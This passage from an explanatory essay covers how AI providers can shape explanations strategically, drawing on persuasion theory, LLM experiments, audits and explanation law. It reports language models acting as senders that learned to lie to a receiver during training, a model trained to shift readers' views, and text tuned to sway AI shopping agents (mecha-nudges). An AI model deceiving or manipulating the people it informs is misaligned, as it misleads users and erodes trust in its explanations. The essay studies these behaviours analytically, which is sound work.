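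The models found the predicted pooling with a lot of help from the algorithm, which penalised the professor for recommendations that the employer would do better to ignore. This penalty effectively built in the obedience constraint, and the results changed substantially without it. The experiment shows that a language model can express a pooling policy in ordinary prose when an optimiser searches for one. It is much weaker evidence that a model would pool cases without such a search, although a company could run a similar search on its customers.

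Hiding the professor's policy from the employer had little effect on how often the professor lied, although in theory it should have reduced the letters to worthless cheap talk. Li, Lin and colleagues suggest that repeated play gave the professor a reputation to protect.

In a longer version, the employer could remember earlier letters. During training, the professor was fairly honest at first, then learned that lying benefited it, and lied so much that the employer retaliated. It eventually settled on a relatively low rate of lying.

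### Receivers that can bargain

The employer could retaliate because a receiver can always ignore the sender. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, argue that this makes long-term persuasion a negotiation. Suppose that the vendor and the doctor negotiate over x, the share of healthy patients who get the "strong evidence" panel. If they agree and she follows the panels, their gains per patient are

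vendor: (1 + 2x)/3, doctor: (1 − 2x)/3

The vendor prefers x = 1/2, which gives it 2/3 and her 0, while she prefers x = 0, which gives each of them 1/3. In the standard model, the vendor announces its policy first, and she can only accept or reject it. If she could first announce that she would ignore any policy that includes healthy patients, the vendor would do best to be honest.

Lin and colleagues first tested five language models on 62 problems with known solutions. Only two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were reliable enough to use. In 12 runs of the long-term persuasion game with o3, the sender got 0.66, almost the maximum, when it always made the proposals. When the two sides took turns, the side that made the final proposal got 0.49 on average. A vendor that got 0.49 would show the panel for about 24% of healthy patients, which would leave the doctor with a gain of 0.18.

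This suggests that much of the sender's advantage comes from proposing first, not just from knowing more. However, the models were prompted to be rational and self-interested, so the experiment is closer to a calculation than an observation of how people negotiate. An individual doctor would also struggle to bargain with a vendor, though a large hospital group choosing between tools might succeed.

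### What simulated readers can show about people

Researchers can test thousands of messages cheaply on simulated readers, but the results can depend heavily on which model is used as the reader. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) had models argue for 475 debatable claims. A second model rated its support for each claim before and after the argument, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side.

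| Persuader | Reader | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

With one message, replacing the reader changed the result far more than replacing the persuader did. All these models are now old, but newer ones could have the same problem. A company that tested its explanations on a single simulated reader might learn mainly about that reader.

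Cheng and You also trained a small model by rewarding it for shifting the reader's view. Over three rounds, its average effect rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also became more persuasive with the two readers it hadn't trained on.

The experiment doesn't directly test for pooling, because it measures only how far the reader moves in the persuader's direction. If the scale measured only belief, a rational reader who understood the persuader's aim would not move on average, since posteriors average to the prior. The consistent gains therefore suggest that the simulated readers were somewhat naive. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 of the conversations, and the reviewers generally found the reader's changes of view reasonable. This makes the simulation more plausible, but the reviewers weren't reporting how far the arguments had moved their own views.

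In their work on framing, Dütting and colleagues compared language models with people more closely. They invented an outdoor clothing brand aimed at fashion-conscious customers and divided its products into four kinds, by whether they were chic or functional and whether they were durable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were given a real brand's slogan and product description, and estimated how likely these customers would think each kind of product was. The researchers also asked 55 people which kind in each possible pair these customers would consider more likely, and converted the answers into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the people's. Claude ranked the four kinds in the same order as the people did, but its probabilities were less similar to theirs. Both models' estimates varied less than the people's.

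Each model then rewrote the text repeatedly. GPT-5.2 estimated what customers would believe after reading each version, and another step scored the text for accuracy. A linear program computed which products the brand should advertise or discount. Both models improved the original text, and Claude, which made bolder changes, improved it more. The models supplied the wording and the estimated beliefs, but the linear program found the best way to reveal or pool the products, so this experiment doesn't show that language models discover pooling either.

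The comparison with people covered only the original text. Simulated readers could match people less closely on the final text, because a search for the most effective wording will tend to favour versions whose effect the simulated reader overestimates. Simulated readers are useful for finding promising explanations and for checking whether a policy works on a reader with known habits. But researchers would need real users to learn how large the effect is, or whether people become suspicious when they know that the provider profits from their decision.

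### When the reader really is a machine

Some users now have an AI agent read for them, so the audience is a language model. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) investigate whether online sellers' text has adapted to such readers. They define a *mecha-nudge* as a change in how choices are presented that influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people.

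In one experiment, GPT-5-mini decided whether to select or pass over products from a collection of more than six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. The experiment measured how well another model could predict those decisions from the listings' text, on a scale from 0 bits (the text doesn't help) to 1 bit (the text allows perfect prediction). Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 scored 0.645 bits. Later ones scored 0.143 bits higher, 40% of the largest possible increase. In a separate study with people, the text became no more useful for predicting their choices, with an estimated change of −0.015 bits.

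AI-written prose doesn't seem to explain the increase, because rewriting old listings with GPT-5-mini added only 0.018 bits. Drug descriptions, which follow standard templates, showed no change. The data can't establish that sellers were trying to influence AI agents, and some may have just copied successful competitors. A higher score means only that the agent's decision is easier to predict, which can happen because a poor product has become easier to reject. The study shows that text can change for machine readers while people notice little difference, but not that sellers have learned to pool bad products with good ones.

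A provider that wanted to do that could test thousands of explanations in private and publish only the one that worked best, if it had access to the model its customers' agents used. It lacks this advantage with human readers.

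## Rival providers, audits and legal duties to explain

A doctor who can't tell what her diagnostic tool leaves out could consult a second tool. A regulator could inspect the first tool or require its vendor to explain more. Economists have modelled all three remedies and found that each can fail.

### When a rival brings out the truth

In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), Gentzkow and Kamenica extend their model to several senders who choose evidence at the same time. A sender can add to what the others reveal but can't remove any of it, so an outcome is stable only if no sender would prefer a more informative one.

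Suppose the vendor in the running example faces an insurer that gains whenever the doctor doesn't treat a patient. Under the vendor's best policy, four ill and four healthy patients in every twelve get the "strong evidence" panel, and the doctor treats all eight. The insurer's tool can show her which of the eight are healthy, so she treats only the four who are ill.

No other form of pooling is stable either, because the insurer gains by identifying the healthy members of any mixed group she would treat, and the vendor gains by identifying the ill members of any mixed group she would not. Full disclosure is therefore the only stable outcome.

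A second vendor that also profits from treatment may not help her. Both vendors can show the same panel for the same patients, and neither has any reason to reveal more. Full disclosure is also stable, because neither vendor could undo the other's disclosure, but it would halve the number of treatments.

The argument also requires that each provider can reveal more on its own. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition can increase or decrease how much senders reveal. They identify the condition under which competing senders never reveal less than colluding ones would, whatever their preferences. Roughly, each sender must be able to bring about any outcome more informative than what the others reveal.

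The condition can fail when tools specialise. Suppose one vendor's tool reads scans, another's reads blood tests, and a drug helps only patients whose two results agree (both normal or both abnormal). Each result is abnormal half of the time, independently of the other, so one result alone leaves the chance of agreement at 1/2. If the doctor prescribes the drug only when that chance is at least 60%, neither vendor gains by showing its result while the other withholds its own, so both may withhold and she treats nobody. If they cooperated, they would show both results and she would treat half of her patients. A rival is therefore more useful if it has access to the same patient data.

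Rivals may also compete to be chosen. *Competitive Information Disclosure by Multiple Senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) models similar senders who each disclose information about the quality of their own proposal. Each discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but full disclosure arises only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. The two opposed senders in Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment also did not disclose fully.

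### Several biased advisers in place of an unbiased one

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when a user with several biased AI systems does as well as she would with one that shared her interests. Their condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs approximately matches her own:

u(a, y) ≈ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c

Here u is the user's payoff from action a in state y, and U₁ to Uₖ are the providers' payoffs. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, and c is a constant. The largest gap between the two sides is ε (epsilon).

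The main example is a doctor who uses tools from several drug companies. Each tool favours better treatment but also favours its own company's drug. If each company's payoff is the patient's benefit plus a bonus of b when the doctor prescribes its drug, then the average payoff across k companies is the patient's benefit plus b/k, whichever drug she picks. Since b/k is the same for every drug, the average ranks the drugs as she would.

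If any one company switched to the explanation policy that is best for the doctor, she would learn which drug to prescribe, no matter which company switched. In equilibrium no company gains by switching, so each does at least as well as it would under the doctor's ideal outcome. The weighted average of their payoffs is therefore at least as high too, and so is the doctor's payoff, which matches that average. If the match is only approximate, she loses at most 2ε. She doesn't need to know the weights.

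The drug example works perfectly only if she always prescribes something. If the best choice may be no drug, the average payoff contains a bonus of b/k for every drug and none for prescribing nothing. The smallest possible ε is then b/(2k), and she can lose up to b/k. With ten companies, the maximum loss is a tenth of the bonus. But if every company earned b from any prescription, the bound would stay at b however many tools she consulted. Tools that sell advertising to the same drug company could have this kind of shared bias.

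The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The vendor and the insurer care only about whether the doctor treats, so no average of their payoffs resembles hers. But she still gets full disclosure because their interests conflict.

The providers also have to take each other into account. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who ignore each other. Eight of the twelve defendants are guilty. The judge would convict all twelve without further evidence, so the prosecutor reveals nothing. The defence lawyer presents the same favourable evidence for the four innocent defendants and four of the guilty ones, and the judge acquits those eight. She makes four mistakes, as many as she would have made with no evidence. A prosecutor who anticipated this would have exposed the four guilty defendants among them. Similarly, consulting two opposed AI systems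 may achieve little if each company designed its system as though users would consult no other.

In another version, the user tries all the systems and then uses only the best one. The 2ε bound, measured against what a single aligned system could achieve, then holds even if no system could tell her everything she needs. The companies still care about her decisions when she uses a rival's tool, as a drug company would.

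Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of imperfectly aligned systems can come close to a person's own judgements. They used one prompt to a language model to represent a person's judgements of 1,000 moral scenarios, and 100 rewordings of the prompt to represent the imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single system. For film ratings by real viewers, the reduction was about 71%. A simple average did worse than the best single system on the films, so the improvement there depended on the choice of weights. Weighted combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to US opinion polls better than the best single model did.

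These tests are encouraging but less demanding than the theorem's condition, which limits the largest error across all actions and states. The average error could be low even if errors are large in the cases a provider cares about. Errors from rewording a prompt are also more likely to cancel out than errors from a commercial interest that all providers share.

Even independent errors can take many systems to cancel. If the systems' errors average to zero, Collina and colleagues' formula guarantees a good match when

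k > ln(2 × actions × states / δ) / (2ε²)

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With two actions, two states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires 254 systems. Fewer might be enough in practice. In simulations with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theory guaranteed, and adding a second provider usually helped considerably.

### Requiring full explanations

*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) describes how a rule requiring every provider to explain its decisions fully could backfire. In its model, two firms sell an AI-based service, such as automated lending. Customers like explanations, which cost the firms nothing to provide.

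Suppose the firms use different explanation methods, and each customer finds one method more helpful. A firm can then charge more to customers who prefer its method. But the more fully both firms explain, the less the method matters, and the harder they have to compete on price. If both explain fully, the method no longer matters, so the price falls to zero and neither firm can recover what it spent on quality.

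The table shows results from their equations when the cost of quality and the cost of a poorly suited explanation are both 1. The third column is the price plus the average cost of a poorly suited explanation.

| Share explained | Price | Average cost to a customer | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.243 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.043 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| 100% | 0 | firms leave | −0.007 |

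Customers benefit from stricter requirements until firms must explain about 98.6%, where profits reach zero. The harm in this example therefore comes entirely from the last small step to full explanation. Without regulation, the firms would explain about 97%, so the best rule would be only slightly better than no rule.

If both firms use the same method, the highest requirement at which an equilibrium exists is much lower, at 44%. Above that, the model doesn't predict a stable outcome. Mohammadi and colleagues count this as a harm from regulation, but the lack of an equilibrium is weaker evidence of harm than a prediction that firms would leave.

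The paper also considers a standard that firms may adopt or ignore. Mandatory explanations generally produce at least as much total welfare as this optional standard, and the same amount when poorly suited explanations do customers little harm. In the published version, the policymaker maximises consumer surplus instead, and flexible policies do better than either full transparency or no regulation.

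The result depends on price competition and on customers valuing explanations for their own sake. A firm in this model decides how much to explain, but it can't pick convenient reasons to influence what customers do. The model therefore gives reason to worry about making products too similar, but little evidence about whether a mandate would prevent persuasion.

### Audits that reward opacity

*Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) shows that audits can have the opposite of their intended effect. In its model, a company chooses how explainable to make its algorithm and how much effort to put into preventing misconduct, such as unlawful discrimination. A more explainable algorithm makes it easier for the company to find and fix problems, but it may also make it easier for a regulator to prove misconduct and impose a fine.

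The company's expected fine is the probability of misconduct, times the probability of an audit, times the probability that the audit detects the misconduct, times the fine. Suppose the probability of misconduct is 10%, the fine is €1 million, and a clearer algorithm would save the company €10,000 in compliance costs.

| Algorithm | Chance of an audit | Chance of detection | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
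| Opaque | 50% | 20% | €10,000 |
| Clear, slightly easier to audit | 50% | 30% | €15,000 |
| Clear, much easier to audit | 50% | 60% | €30,000 |
| Clear, slightly easier to audit, and a target for audits | 80% | 30% | €24,000 |

In the second row, the expected fine rises by €5,000, which is less than the saving, so the company chooses the clear algorithm. In the third row, it rises by €20,000, so the company prefers to stay opaque. Lambin and Raizonville find that companies may make their algorithms less explainable than they would without audits.

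In the last row, companies have to disclose how explainable their algorithms are. The regulator may then concentrate on the more explainable ones because its audits are more likely to succeed there, which Lambin and Raizonville call *regulatory opportunism*. But disclosure also has a helpful effect, because a company with a more explainable algorithm is more likely to comply with the law, so the regulator has less reason to audit it. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how much explainability helps the auditor compared with how much it helps the company.

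If explainability doesn't affect the chance of detection, audits always encourage companies to invest in it, and disclosure strengthens the incentive. This supports Bordt and colleagues' advice that examiners should test a system's decisions instead of relying on its explanations. An auditor who compares decisions for men and women doesn't need a clear algorithm, so the company gains less by using an opaque one to avoid detection.

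Lambin and Raizonville suggest minimum standards of explainability for cases where audits would backfire, though someone would have to define and measure explainability. Their model assumes that the regulator has to prove misconduct, so an unclear result favours the company. They expect incentives would be stronger if companies had to prove their innocence instead. The published version, *From Black Box to Glass Box* (2025), keeps the main conclusion that audits may encourage black-box algorithms.

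### When disclosure became compulsory

Food labels provide a field test of unravelling. When labelling was voluntary, the theory predicted that customers would assume any unlabelled salad dressing was among the fattiest. Alan Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied dressings before and after US law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, low-fat dressings carried labels and most of the fattier ones didn't, although the unlabelled ones varied considerably in fat. After the law, the fattiest dressings lost market share. Customers had apparently not inferred from a missing label how much fat those dressings contained.

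In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the hygiene grade cards that Los Angeles County introduced for restaurant windows in 1998. Inspection scores rose, and restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. If diners had already treated a restaurant's silence about its inspection results as bad news, the cards should have made less difference.

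Jin and Leslie also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader disputed this in 2019. They pointed out that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the cards arrived, and they found similar falls in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. This makes the effect on health doubtful, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from food labels that voluntary disclosure can stop well short of unravelling.

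A restaurant's grade card or a food's fat content is also much simpler than an AI explanation. Officials define the measure, and every seller reports the same one. If each restaurant had been allowed to choose its most informative inspection result, diners would have had a much less reliable way to compare restaurants.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. One dispute over this right began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. According to the judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found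 in 2019 that this didn't explain her score well enough.

A second Austrian court asked an expert what the company would have to provide. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that it had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

To let her verify this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list matters because a single explanation can't show whether a company applies its stated rule consistently, while comparing many scores could reveal the policy behind them.

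In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Case C-203/22 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person concerned can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not enough, and it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

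That suggestion resembles the recourse rule that would require a lender to state the outcome with and without a repayment. It would give applicants more useful information than a list of factors. But a company could still choose which changes to mention, and with a complex model it may have more than a hundred to choose from.

Companies can't avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. They must give the information they claim is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. The GDPR therefore makes explanations partly checkable, because the applicant can check the personal data and an authority can obtain what it needs to check the rest. But this protection is slow for an individual. More than five years passed between the 2019 decision and the Court's ruling.

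Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. People have this right when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, but not to a diagnostic aid that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

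Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems, so the amended timetable is worth checking before relying on the article. Article 86 requires an explanation but gives the person no means of verifying it, so they would have to rely on other rights, such as those in the GDPR.

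In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit reporting agencies to list the key factors that lowered a consumer's score, as Mohammadi and colleagues note. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

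The commentary also accepts more than one method of selecting the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points each for income and length of employment. People who only just qualified average 18 and 15, while all applicants average 20 and 24. The larger shortfall is in income by the first method (8 points against 5) but in employment by the second (14 against 10), and both answers would be true.

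These US rules prohibit invented reasons, which moves lenders from cheap talk towards verifiable disclosure. But applicants can usually check only the facts about themselves. They can't tell whether the lender chose the most important reasons or the least embarrassing ones unless a regulator or court examines the scoring system. A rule that fixed the selection method in advance would give lenders less room to choose.

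### Assessors inside AI companies

An AI company could also let outside assessors work inside it, with access that a customer could never get. They could read its logs and see the settings of its explanation method, as well as the explanations the company chose to show.

How much users learned from this would depend on who controlled publication. Under one possible arrangement, the assessors write their own reports and the company can't veto them, but it agrees the scope of their work beforehand, can redact confidential information and can ask for publication delays.

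In the theory's terms, these rights would give the company limited control over disclosure. A company that can redact a report but not rewrite it can withhold facts but cannot falsify them. How much this limit protects readers depends partly on whether they can see that something is missing.

Suppose that 20% of systems have a serious fault, and that a company always redacts the evidence of one. It also redacts something for legitimate reasons in 10% of reports on sound systems. If the report marks its redactions, a reader who sees one should estimate the probability of a fault as

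0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.71

A report with no redactions would show that the system was sound. If the redactions were invisible, every report would look the same and the reader's estimate would stay at 20%. A company allowed to make only narrow redactions might not be able to hide a fault at all, so this example shows the most that redaction could conceal.

An audit's agreed scope can matter more than redactions to its report, because assessors can't report what they didn't examine. A vendor could let assessors test its diagnostic aid's accuracy but not compare its explanations with the scores behind them. The assessors might then publish everything they found without learning which patients the vendor had pooled under the same explanation.

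Delays matter most when companies update their systems often. If a report on one version appears after the next has replaced it, users learn about the old version too late to change how they used it.
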